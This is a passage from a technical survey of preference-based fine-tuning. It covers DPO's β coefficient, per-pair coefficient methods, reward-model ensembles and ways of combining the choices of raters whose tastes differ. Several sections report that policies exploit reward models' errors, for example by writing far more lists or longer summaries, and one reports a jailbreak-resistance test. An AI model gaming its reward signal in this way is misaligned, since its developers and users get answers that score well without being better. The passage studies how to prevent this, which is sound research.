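The divergence peaks near β = 0.0025, whereas it would fall steadily as β rose if β acted only as a KL penalty. The margins also show that the runs hadn't reached the end points described in the derivation. The fitted reward gap, βΔ, rises from 0.008 in the first row to 3.7 in the last, but it depends on the raters and should be about the same in every row.

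Kruzhilov's explanation is that β also affects training speed. The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the margin Δ has size β × σ(−βΔ). At the start, when Δ = 0, this is β/2, so cutting β by a factor of ten makes the first step ten times smaller. The measured gradients followed this rule to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of β.

To predict where training ends, Kruzhilov assumes that a pair stops having any effect once its gradient falls below some threshold τ. Solving β × σ(−βΔ) = τ gives a final margin of

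Δ = (1/β) × log(β/τ − 1).

If β is below 2τ, the gradient starts below the threshold and the policy never changes. The final margin is largest at β ≈ 4.6τ and declines as β increases further. On HelpSteer3, the location of this peak implies that τ is about 0.0006, and fitting the full margin curve gives nearly the same value.

Both estimates come from the same runs, so their agreement doesn't test the theory on new data. The boundary is also less sharp than the formula suggests. According to the formula, the policy shouldn't have moved at all with β = 0.001, but it reached about a third of the peak divergence. The formula does explain why there is a peak, which the statistical derivation can't.

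This effect is separate from the raters' noise. The noise scale affects which policy fits the choices best, and that policy is the same for every optimizer and learning rate, whereas the peak shifts with the learning rate. Kruzhilov removes the effect by dividing the loss by β, which leaves the best policy unchanged but stops β from scaling the gradient. Under SGD, dividing the learning rate by β does the same.

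Halving β to compensate for noisier raters is the right correction at the end point, but with SGD and a fixed learning rate it may have the opposite effect. On HelpSteer3, halving β from 0.002 to 0.001 reduced the KL divergence from 0.83 to 0.35. Most developers use optimizers such as AdamW, which divide each step by the typical size of recent gradients and so largely cancel the factor of β. Kruzhilov estimates that this cancellation works well for ordinary values of β, from 0.01 to 0.2. With AdamW, policies stayed near the reference model only when β was extremely small, such as one millionth.

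DPO's loss does not measure how far a policy has moved from the reference model. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated preferences, Kruzhilov compared a run at β = 0.01 with one at twice the β and half the learning rate. Their held-out losses were almost the same, but the first policy's KL divergence from the reference model was about three times as large. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, differed by about 14 percentage points. The loss depends only on β × Δ, so two policies can predict the raters' choices equally well while behaving very differently. Measuring KL divergence or answer quality would reveal the difference.

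### Coefficients that vary between comparisons

A developer who knew how noisy the raters were on each prompt could correct for it by setting β = λ/s for each prompt, which makes the effective coefficient equal to λ everywhere. Prompts that are harder to judge would get a smaller β. With β = 0.5 on the easy prompt above and 0.25 on the hard one, the policy would give the better answer 88% of the time on both.

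Several methods vary β, but doing so doesn't require estimating noise. Most preference datasets contain only one judgment of each pair, so any coefficient specific to a pair must rely on information beyond that judgment.

*SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings from language models to set β for each preference pair. Three models examined each of about 60,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, using three different prompts. They rated the size of the difference between the answers from 0 to 1, and their confidence that the difference was real and the recorded preference was justified. The method multiplies the two ratings and converts the product into a β between 0.03 and 0.3.

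Confidence is a plausible stand-in for low noise, but the size of the difference belongs instead in the reward gap, which training is supposed to learn from the choices. A large difference that the models rate with low confidence (0.9 × 0.5) and a moderate one that they rate with high confidence (0.5 × 0.9) both get a β of about 0.15. Separate ratings could in principle have helped distinguish preference strength from noise, but multiplying the ratings combines the two again.

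He and colleagues present β as a way to make clear errors, such as false or unsafe statements, affect training more than differences of style, not as an estimate of noise. They describe a larger β as giving stronger updates, which is true at the start of training, when a pair with β = 0.3 has ten times the gradient of a pair with β = 0.03. But the first pair's gradient also fades sooner, and once both margins exceed about 10, the pair with the smaller β has the larger gradient. Margins of this size are common, and the average in Kruzhilov's HelpSteer3 runs was at least 12.

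A small β for doubtful pairs therefore makes the policy change slowly at first but lets it move further in the end. He and colleagues prove that no fixed set of weights on the pairs' losses can reproduce this behaviour, because a fixed weight scales a pair's gradient by the same factor throughout training. This proof doesn't establish that their method's coefficients measure noise.

They tested the method on four language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Compared with ordinary DPO using a tuned β, it improved the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for two of the four. It also removed the need to tune β separately for each model. These results help show whether the method is useful, but emphasizing informative pairs could improve the win rate even if the coefficients were unrelated to the raters' consistency.

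β-DPO (2024) adjusts β for each training batch according to the margins that the policy currently assigns to the pairs. A large margin may mean that the raters were consistent, that they cared a great deal, or that the policy has already learned the pair. Adaptive preference scaling (2024) gives each pair its own scale, chosen while minimizing the reward model's loss. When there is only one recorded choice per pair, that scale reflects the form of the loss more than how much the rater cared.

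MallowsPO comes closest to modeling noise that differs between prompts. It gives each prompt a dispersion index, meant to represent how much people's preferences vary on that prompt, and uses the index to scale the DPO margin. But it approximates the index from how uncertain a language model's next-word predictions are in the answers. A request for a poem allows many continuations, so the predictions will be uncertain, yet raters may still agree about which of two poems is better. Checking whether the index tracks rater noise would require several people to judge the same pairs, or the same people to judge them twice. MixDPO instead estimates a distribution of β from the raters' choices.

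## Reward-model ensembles, 2023 to 2026

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, whether or not the reward model scores the policy's answers correctly. Ensembles are meant to catch the reward model's errors directly. If one member wrongly gives a bad answer a high score, the others may not, and combining the scores cautiously can stop the policy from exploiting the error.

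In an early use of reward-model ensembles, in 2022, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving used disagreement between the models to choose which comparisons to send to raters. This worked no better than choosing at random, according to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026). Gleave and Irving suspected that their models were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained language model.

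### Five models instead of one

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ensembles prevent overoptimization, in which a policy's score keeps rising while its answers get worse. It compared three rules for combining the members' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ is a weight the developer chooses. A single member's large overestimate can still inflate the mean, and the other two rules are more cautious.

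The researchers needed to know the true reward to measure quality, so they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters to label the better answer in each pair. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels, in ensembles of five. The members of each ensemble differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer and the order of the data. In some experiments, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among raters.

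In best-of-n selection with n up to 12,500, ensembles improved the final true reward over the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% when some labels were reversed. With some labels reversed, averaging the ensemble's rewards still led to overoptimization, but taking the minimum or penalizing variance did not. In reinforcement learning, those two methods reduced overoptimization, and adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed β = 0.2 to prevent it, which noticeably lowered the final reward.

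Reversing a quarter of the labels is a crude model of rater noise because it made every pair equally likely to get the wrong label, whereas under the Bradley-Terry model raters make more mistakes on close pairs. The clean labels are also unusual because they always favour the answer with the higher true reward, r. This corresponds to a noise scale, s, of zero, so the fitted rewards r/s have no finite size and the scores can keep growing until training stops.

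### Errors that all members share

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used mostly human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

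Ensembles worked best when their members came from different pretraining runs. In one test, the largest reward models selected summaries of Reddit posts, and a bigger model compared these with the reference model's summaries. The selected summaries won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with the mean score of five that shared a pretraining run, and 90% with the mean score of five from different runs. The combining rule generally mattered little, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

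Even the more diverse ensembles failed when all the members made the same mistake. In the chatbot data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, but after training against an ensemble, the policy wrote lists about half the time. Summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moved to kinds of answers far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolated wrongly in the same direction.

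They also dealt with the arbitrary constant in each model's scores, which can differ from prompt to prompt. If one member adds 10 to its score for every answer to a prompt, the ensemble's minimum score will nearly always come from another member, regardless of what the first has learned. They added a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. This roughly fixes the zero point but not the size of the gaps between scores, so one member's gaps can still be twice another's.

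Later work has mostly confirmed that diversity helps and that shared errors limit the benefit. In *BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, a more diverse ensemble raised the average result on text-only tests from 80.7 to 82.7. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members' errors average out to zero, the ensemble's policy approaches the best possible one as members are added, with a shortfall proportional to 1/√n for n members. Adding members doesn't remove a bias they all share.

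It is less clear how much compute a sufficiently diverse ensemble needs. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* that one network with three output layers, or "heads", performed about as well as three separate reward models. However, *UMM-RM* (2025) cites work in which ensemble members that each had their own small set of adjustments throughout the network were more effective against reward hacking than separate heads.

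### Disagreement between members and noise in raters

Ensemble members trained on the same labels are all affected by the same rater noise. With unlimited data and thorough training, each would learn r/s, the true reward divided by the noise scale. If answer A's true reward is 2.2 higher than B's, all five members would put A ahead by 2.2 when s = 1 and by 1.1 when s = 2. They would agree in both cases, so s can't be estimated from their disagreement. Averaging their outputs wouldn't recover the true reward either, because the average would also be r/s, and a policy trained on it would still depend on the effective KL coefficient, β·s.

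*RewardUQ* (2026) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge. The Bradley-Terry model assumes a fixed reward function and treats only the raters' choices as random. The reward model's uncertainty about the reward is therefore entirely epistemic, and more data can reduce it.

With limited data the members do disagree, but the amount is a poor guide to the raters' noise. Suppose each member learns from its own 100 judgments of A and B. The standard error of its fitted gap is about 1/√(100 × p × (1 − p)), where p is the share of judgments that favour A. If doubling the noise lowers p from 90% to 75%, the standard error falls from 0.33 to 0.23, so the members' scores move closer together. (As a share of the gap, the error rises from 15% to 21%.)

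Coste and colleagues saw the opposite. When they reversed a quarter of the labels, the variance between ensemble members started much higher. Their members had to generalize across many prompts from one judgment per pair, and contradictory labels probably left more room for the random seed to affect the result. More disagreement between members can be a symptom of more noise when only the labels change, as in this experiment, but in an ordinary dataset it could equally come from fewer comparisons or from stopping training early.

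Disagreement can also understate the uncertainty from limited data. If 80 of 100 raters happen to choose A when the long-run rate is 75%, every member trained on those judgments will tend towards a gap of 1.4 instead of 1.1, so the members will agree despite the error. Training each member on a different random resample of the judgments, as Gleave and Irving did, would expose some of this error. Coste and colleagues trained every member on all the data because models trained on less of it performed worse.

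Measuring rater disagreement requires several judgments of the same answers, so *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) calculates the spread across repeated annotations separately from the spread across an ensemble. Other reward models output a variance with each score, as in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026).

### When members agree on the order but not the scale

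Suppose one member of an ensemble gives answer A a score of 1, another gives it 2, and both give B a score of 0. Both members prefer A. A's mean score is 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and B's are both 0. If the developer subtracts three times the standard deviation from the mean, A's combined score is 1.5 − 3 × 0.5 = 0, which ties with B. If the developer subtracts a larger multiple, B scores higher than A.

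The table compares several rules. The last column shows how often the best policy gives A if the reference model gives each answer half the time and β is 0.5.

| Combining rule | A's score | B's score | Policy gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.5 | 0 | 95% |
| Minimum | 1 | 0 | 88% |
| Mean minus 1 × standard deviation | 1 | 0 | 88% |
| Mean minus 2 × standard deviation | 0.5 | 0 | 73% |
| Mean minus 3 × standard deviation | 0 | 0 | 50% |

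Taking the minimum can't reverse a unanimous preference for A over B, because the member that gives A its lowest score gives B an even lower one. But it distorts the gaps between scores. Suppose two members score answer A at 1 and 2, B at 0 and 0, and C at −1 and −2. The mean puts A, B and C at 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The minimum puts them at 1, 0 and −2, and subtracting three standard deviations from the mean puts them at 0, 0 and −3. Under that penalty, the policy would learn to avoid bad answers but not to prefer good answers to average ones. The distortion also depends on where each member's zero lies, which raters' choices don't determine.

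Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan measured disagreement among ten reward models in two papers, *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024), which they have since revised, and *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025). The ten models scored the preferred and the rejected answer in each pair from four test sets. For each pair, the team calculated the variance across the models of the preferred answer's score and of the gap between the two scores. The table gives the medians from the revised 2024 paper.

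| Test set | Variance of the preferred answer's score | Variance of the reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Chat, hard | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

The variances of the gaps are much smaller, which suggests that much of the spread in scores came from constants that shifted both answers' scores equally and so cancel in the gap. The gaps still vary, so the models must also differ in some other way, which both papers call "genuine disagreement".

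That conclusion doesn't follow, because differences in scale would also make the gaps vary. If the models' gaps on a Chat pair averaged 4 points and their scales had a standard deviation of 29%, the variance would be about 1.38 even if all ten preferred the same answer by the same amount in their own units. The low variance on Reasoning could mean that the models agree closely there, or that they give the two answers similar scores, since scale differences have little effect on small gaps.

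The variances therefore show that the models differ by more than constants, but they could still differ only by constants and scale. Counting how often the models prefer different answers would give direct evidence of disagreement. One could also check, as in the Swait-Louviere test, whether one model's reward gaps are proportional to another's.

The models were also less independent than the papers suggest. All ten were linear heads on one frozen language model, and the team trained them together on the same comparisons for half a pass through the data. Training a linear head on fixed features is logistic regression, which normally has one best solution, so longer training would have brought the heads closer together however noisy the raters were. Much of the spread among them may reflect different starting weights.

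### Comparing methods at equal KL

Combining ensemble members changes the scale of the reward, and therefore the relative strength of the KL penalty. In the first table, the gap between A and B is two thirds as large under the minimum as under the mean, so the minimum with β = 0.5 gives the same policy as the mean with β = 0.75. A researcher who tested both at β = 0.5 would find that the minimum kept the policy closer to the reference model. They might attribute this to the minimum being more conservative, although using the mean with a higher β would have had the same effect. At equal KL, the first four rules in that table give identical policies. With more than two answers, a rule can also change the order of the answers or the relative sizes of the gaps between them, and only those changes can improve the optimal policy at a given KL.

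Averaging also reduces the spread of scores, because independent errors partly cancel. If half the variance in each member's scores is independent error, averaging five members reduces the standard deviation by 23%.

A variance penalty with a fixed λ is stronger when raters are more consistent, because halving the raters' noise doubles every fitted reward, which doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. When the members give A scores of 1 and 2, the penalty makes A tie with B at λ = 6, but when those scores double to 2 and 4, the tie comes at λ = 3. A penalty on the standard deviation avoids this, since the standard deviation grows in proportion to the mean.

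Best-of-n results are the easiest to interpret because best-of-n ignores the size of the scores, so the gains that Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues found at a given n must come from better rankings. The twentyfold difference in β between a single model and an ensemble is harder to interpret, because part of it could come from the size of the scores. Coste and colleagues also plotted true reward against KL divergence, using values recorded during training, but Eisenstein and colleagues object that a policy partway through training may not be the best available at its KL. They instead trained policies roughly to convergence at several values of β and compared the resulting curves. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs still did best.

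In their 2025 paper, Banerjee and colleagues multiply the KL penalty for each answer by the variance of its score. In one experiment, they trained 80 policies with this method and 80 with an ordinary KL penalty. With the new method, 5% of policies did worse than the reference model, compared with 29% with the ordinary penalty. But the ordinary penalty, as written, has a coefficient of 1, while the typical variance on the test sets was about 4 or 5. If the variances were similar during training, the new method also applied a much stronger KL penalty on average, which could by itself have kept the policies from learning to give bad answers.

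The revised paper makes a fairer comparison by dividing each centred score by its variance, rescaling the results to the size of the original scores, and comparing policies under the same ceiling on KL divergence. With a ceiling of 2 nats, a 7-billion-parameter policy had a 47% chance of doing worse than the reference model with ordinary training, 46% with Coste and colleagues' variance penalty, and 6% with the new method. The variance penalty also made almost no difference at the other ceilings or with a smaller policy. This weakens the case for that penalty, although the test used only λ = 0.1, and Coste and colleagues had found that 0.5 worked best for best-of-n.

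The new method's advantage is large, but the comparison isn't quite at equal KL divergence from the reference model. The team evaluated each policy at its last checkpoint below a given KL ceiling, so the results for even the highest ceilings include policies that never moved far from the reference model. Some of the reduction in risk could come from policies that stayed closer to it.

### Putting the members on one scale

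Developers can remove scale differences by dividing each member's scores by their standard deviation on a common set of answers. In the example, if the second member's scores are generally twice as spread out as the first's, halving them gives A a score of 1 from both members. The standard deviation of A's two scores is then zero, and A beats B at any penalty weight. Christiano and colleagues scaled scores this way in 2017, but the formulas in the two 2023 papers combine unscaled scores.

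Researchers who combine different kinds of reward now often normalize them first. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) normalizes the outputs of reward models trained on different types of feedback before averaging them, because the outputs differ in scale. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a study of image generators, combines a preference score with a checklist score for how well an image matches its description. In a weighted sum without normalization, the reward with the larger variance dominates. When the team normalized each reward separately, training improved faithfulness to the description by 10.5% and the preference score by 3.5%. Training on either reward alone made the other worse.

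This is good evidence for normalizing rewards that measure different things, but weaker evidence for normalizing ensemble members that learn from the same comparisons, whose scales probably differ less. A direct test would be to train policies with and without rescaled members and compare them at equal KL.

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) calculates the standard deviation of rewards over a batch. If the batch contains many prompts, the standard deviation also reflects the arbitrary constant that a reward model adds to the rewards for each prompt. For an ensemble, it would be better to measure each model's scale using the gaps between answers to the same prompt in a common dataset, because the constants cancel in those gaps.

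*DARC* (2026) normalizes each reward model's scores within each prompt, as GRPO does. This removes the additive constants but can exaggerate trivial disagreements. If one model scores response A 0.01 above response B and another scores B 0.01 above A, their normalized scores will look completely opposed. Using one scale per model, estimated from many prompts, would keep the disagreement small.

Rescaling also magnifies the errors of members that have learned little and gives those members more weight. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), which combines reward models for filling in missing parts of images, found that removing a weak member improved results, even though it made the ensemble less diverse. Developers can check each member's accuracy on held-out comparisons before deciding whether to rescale or drop it.

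If ensemble members are trained on the same labels, differences in their reward scales come from training, not from the raters, so removing them discards little information. If each member is trained on labels from a different group of raters, the differences may also reflect how consistently each group judges or how much it cares about the answers. Rescaling every group's scores to the same spread would then amount to assuming that all the groups care equally.

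## Raters who want different things, 2023 to 2026

Most developers fit one reward model to all raters' choices. When raters want different things, no single set of scores can match them all, and the loss function determines how much each rater's choices count. Researchers usually judge the compromise against the average reward across raters (many papers call rewards "utilities"), which a utilitarian would want to maximize. An average requires a unit that means the same for every rater, and choices provide one only if we assume that all raters have the same noise scale.

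### The Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes what a reward model learns when raters' choices depend on hidden context, meaning factors missing from the model's training data. These include the rater's identity, the instructions the rater was following, and random errors of judgment.

If raters compare every pair of answers equally often, a Bradley-Terry reward model provably ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the other answers. Fitting the model moves each score up or down until the answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, so it must also have a higher actual one.

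The Borda count can differ from the average reward even if raters never make mistakes. The table gives the rewards of two imaginary groups.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward to 60% of raters | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward to 40% of raters | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average reward | 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Average win rate | 60% | 70% | 20% |

In one example, raters compare three answers, A, B and C. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B loses to A but always beats C, so B has the highest average win rate. A reward model would score B about 0.3 above A and predict that 58% of raters choose B over A, when only 40% do. The model ranks B above A even though, in every pair, most raters choose the answer with the higher average reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that such cases exist. They also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from choices with hidden context,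 even with unlimited data.

In their main example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, even though mentioning it would only slightly bother these customers and would be very valuable to a poorer minority.

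The ranking also depends on which answers the developer compares. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) give an example in which DPO reverses its ranking of two answers when a third answer's share of the sampled alternatives rises from 2% to 4%. They also estimated rewards for the options in 1,519 questions from American opinion surveys. For 306 questions, changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the winner.

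Ordinary rater noise can change a reward model's ranking of answers only when raters' tastes also differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that if hidden context only adds independent errors with the same distribution to every answer's reward, the model ranks answers by average reward. If raters share the same tastes, differences in how noisy they are don't change the ranking either. For every rater, the better of two answers is more likely to beat any given rival, so it also has the higher win rate in the pooled data.

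### A consistent minority

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A with log-odds of 0.4, so each picks A 60% of the time. The other 40% prefer B with log-odds of 3, so each picks B 95% of the time. Overall, raters pick A in only about 38% of comparisons, and a reward model trained on these comparisons scores B about 0.5 above A. The table gives two explanations of these choices.

| Explanation | Majority's reward gap and noise scale | Minority's reward gap and noise scale | Average reward gap |
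|---|---|---|---|
| The minority cares more | 0.4 for A, s = 1 | 3 for B, s = 1 | 0.96 for B |
| The minority is more consistent | 0.4 for A, s = 1 | 0.4 for B, s = 0.13 | 0.08 for A |

A utilitarian can accept the model's preference for B if the minority cares more. But the raters would make the same choices if the minority were merely more consistent, and in that case the model has given careful raters extra weight and chosen the answer with the lower average reward. The minority may also both care more and be more consistent, and A has the higher average reward whenever the minority's noise scale is less than a fifth of the majority's. Distinguishing these explanations requires an assumption about each rater's noise or another kind of measurement, such as response times.

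A rater's influence on the pooled result depends on how far their own choice rate is from 50%. The distance is about 10 percentage points for a majority rater and about 45 for a minority rater, so each minority rater counts for about 4.6 times as much. Giving each person one vote would make the ratio 1, and adding up log-odds would make it 7.5. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In this example, a majority rater could increase their influence fivefold by choosing A every time.

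When raters' tastes differ, even a noise scale that they all share can change the ranking. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups who judge summaries. The first values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. The second values short ones at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0. The third values medium ones at 1 and the others at 0. The average reward is 1.33 for long and short summaries and 1 for medium ones. But with a noise scale of s = 1, medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons with each of the other two kinds, so the model ranks them first. With s = 2, they win 47.6% and the model ranks them last.

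More noise improves the ranking here because the logistic function is nearly straight for small fitted gaps, so averaging choice probabilities is almost like averaging rewards. The function flattens out for large gaps, so strong preferences count for less than they should. The noise scale therefore cancels out of best-of-n selection only when raters share the same tastes.

### A distribution of rewards for each answer

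Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a range of possible rewards for each answer. In one version, the model gives answer A a mean μ_A and a standard deviation σ_A, and predicts that raters choose A over B with probability

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is Thurstone's law of 1927 with uncorrelated errors, and the standard deviations play the role of his discriminal dispersions. Another version gives each answer a probability for each of several reward levels.

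They tested both versions on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which raters judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A model trained on the combined data has no information about which instruction applied to a pair. For the first version, r², the share of the variation in rewards that comes from differences between the answers' means, was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The drop in the combined data is good evidence of a conflict between the two instructions, because r² was higher when each kind of judgment was used separately. The difference between 0.89 and 0.77 is harder to interpret, because raters may disagree more about harm or may judge it less consistently.

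The researchers then used the distributions to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to the safe one for 25% of these prompts. The second version of the new model preferred the harmful answer for 32% when the researchers compared mean rewards, but for 13% when they compared the first percentile of each distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, and the ordinary model's was 68%.

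Comparing low percentiles penalizes any answer with a wide distribution. This is the intended effect for a harmful but helpful answer. But a technical answer that raters find hard to judge could also get a wide distribution, even if they would all value it highly on reflection.

### Distortion

If no method can always find the answer with the highest average reward, it is useful to know how far short a method can fall. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this with a quantity from voting theory. A training method's distortion is the highest average reward that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average reward of the policy the method produces, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that users may get as little as half the average reward they could have had.

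In Gölz and colleagues' model, each rater's rewards can be any numbers from 0 to 1, and all raters choose by the Bradley-Terry formula with the same noise scale, s. The paper uses a temperature parameter, β, equal to 1/s, which is called k here to avoid confusion with the KL coefficient. k is the largest gap a rater can have between the fitted rewards of two answers. If a rater would pick the worst possible answer over the best possible answer 1% of the time, k is log 99, or about 4.6.

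Gölz and colleagues proved that if each rater makes one choice, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)),

however many raters there are. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. It doesn't fit a reward model, but looks for a policy whose answers raters would choose at least half the time against those of any other allowed policy.

Without a KL constraint, RLHF and DPO pick the Borda winner, and Gölz and colleagues showed that the distortion of both methods is then at most D². Alipour and Goyal (2026) proved in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that the Borda count's distortion is at most 2D, which is lower than D² when D is above 2. The table gives the lower of the two bounds.

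| Chance of picking the worst answer over the best | k | Nash learning | RLHF and DPO without a KL constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.37 | at most 1.89 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | at most 4.69 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.46 | at most 6.92 |

The guarantees get worse as raters become more consistent because, with unlimited data, their errors are the only evidence of how strong their preferences are. Raters who never made errors would choose the same way whether they cared a little or a lot.

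The lower bound comes from a population in which every pair of answers splits its comparisons evenly. For k = 4.6, suppose that 19% of raters value answer A at 1 and everything else at 0, while 81% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Each answer then wins half of its comparisons with any other, so the data can't be used to distinguish A from the rest, although its average reward is 0.19 and the others' is 0.08. The ratio is 2.3, and it approaches 2.34 as the majority's reward for the other answers shrinks.

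This calculation assumes that both groups have the same noise scale. Suppose the majority has k = 4.6 but the minority is noisier, with k = 1. The minority's choices now favour A less consistently, so it takes a larger minority to balance the majority, and A's advantage in average reward grows. The ratio can reach (4.6/4)/(σ(1) − 0.5), or about 5. Applying Gölz and colleagues' proof to these two noise scales also gives Nash learning a guarantee of about 5, instead of 2.34. If the choices of the people who care most can be arbitrarily noisy, there is no finite guarantee.

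### The effect of the KL constraint

Gölz and colleagues also studied policies that must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, but the worst-case distortion of RLHF grows at least exponentially with k.

Suppose again that k = 4.6. For 96% of raters, answer C is worth 1, A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0. For the other 4%, B is worth 1 and A and C are worth 0. Against C, A wins 4.4% of comparisons and B wins 4.9%, because the 4% almost always choose B over C. If nearly all the data on A and B come from comparisons with C, the reward model will score B above A. This does no harm if the policy can give C, the best answer. But if the reference model almost never gives C, the KL constraint may force the policy to choose between A and B. RLHF then favours B, which has an average reward of 0.04, over A, which has 0.19. Raters who compared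 A with B directly would choose A 69% of the time.

The problem can be worse if the developer doesn't draw the two answers in a pair independently. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of RLHF then has no upper limit for any k.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace the exponential result to a mismatch between the distribution of answers that raters compare and the reference model's own distribution. They analyse a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards. In a representative case, its distortion is roughly proportional to k × B, where B is an upper bound on the log-ratio between an answer's probabilities under the two distributions. If the distributions match, distortion grows only in proportion to k, as it does for Nash learning. Developers can therefore avoid much of the danger by collecting comparisons of the reference model's own answers,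 which is harder with a public dataset full of other models' answers.

A policy can do well on average and still do poorly for particular groups. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the optimal guarantee to many overlapping groups by letting the policy respond differently to different groups. They tested the method by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. In the worst-off group, average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The method's guarantee about average reward assumes that everyone has the same noise scale, and because the choices were simulated, the test can't show whether that is true of real coffee drinkers.

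### Knowing who made each choice

Shirali and colleagues ask how much a developer could gain by recording which choices came from the same rater, or from the same type of rater. They aim for the average reward across types, and show that a plain or weighted average is the only rule for combining rewards that gives the same ranking of answers for every set of rewards consistent with the choices.

If all types of rater have the same noise scale, adding a constant is the only change to one type's rewards that leaves its choices the same, and it doesn't affect the ranking by average. If noise scales can differ, multiplying one type's rewards and noise by 10 also leaves its choices the same, but it can change which answer has the highest average, so the average fails the test as well.

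Shirali and colleagues' first method needs only two choices from each rater. Standard DPO treats the pooled choice rate as if it came from a single rater with the average reward gap. In the 60/40 example, the average fitted gap is 0.96 in favour of B. A single rater with that gap would choose A 28% of the time, but the actual rate is 38%. The method adds a correction that depends on the variance of the reward gap across raters, which it estimates from how often the same rater makes the same choice twice. If all raters were identical, a rater would pick A both times in 14% of cases, but in the example this happens in 22%. The corrected prediction is 36%, much closer to the actual rate.

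The formula sets s = 1 for every rater, so it converts differences in choice rates into differences in reward gaps. If some raters differ from the others only in being more consistent, it still assigns them larger gaps.

The second method has one rater of every type judge each pair, and uses only the pairs on which they all agree. If three of five types favor A with log-odds of 0.4 and the other two favor B with log-odds of 3, all five raters pick B in 5.9% of cases and A in 0.05%. The logarithm of the ratio between these rates is 4.8, which is the sum of the five gaps, counting gaps towards A as negative. Dividing by five gives the average gap, 0.96. This works because a rater's odds of choosing B over A are the exponential of the fitted gap, so multiplying the raters' odds adds their gaps.

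But the method discards the other 94% of cases. Shirali and colleagues proved that, with more than three types, any loss function that trains a policy directly on the choices and converges to the right policy must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. Developers who want to use all the data can accept an approximate answer, like the first method's, or train a separate reward model for each type and average the scores.

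Differences in noise scale affect both exact approaches in the same way. The sum of the gaps is a sum of fitted rewards, r/s, so a type with half the noise gets twice the weight. Averaging separate reward models has the same effect. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that rankings of three or more answers are necessary to identify hidden types of rater, but these rankings wouldn't remove the scale problem, because under a logit model they also depend on rewards only through r/s.

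Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimous-choice method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, an open language model, on answers that three simulated types of rater judged by length. The resulting reward model agreed with the average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training. For policies, the figures were 71.7% and 67.4%. To build the training data, they drew fresh judgments of each pair until all three types agreed, but the comparison does not count the judgments they discarded. All three types also had the same noise scale in the simulation.

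### The sign estimator

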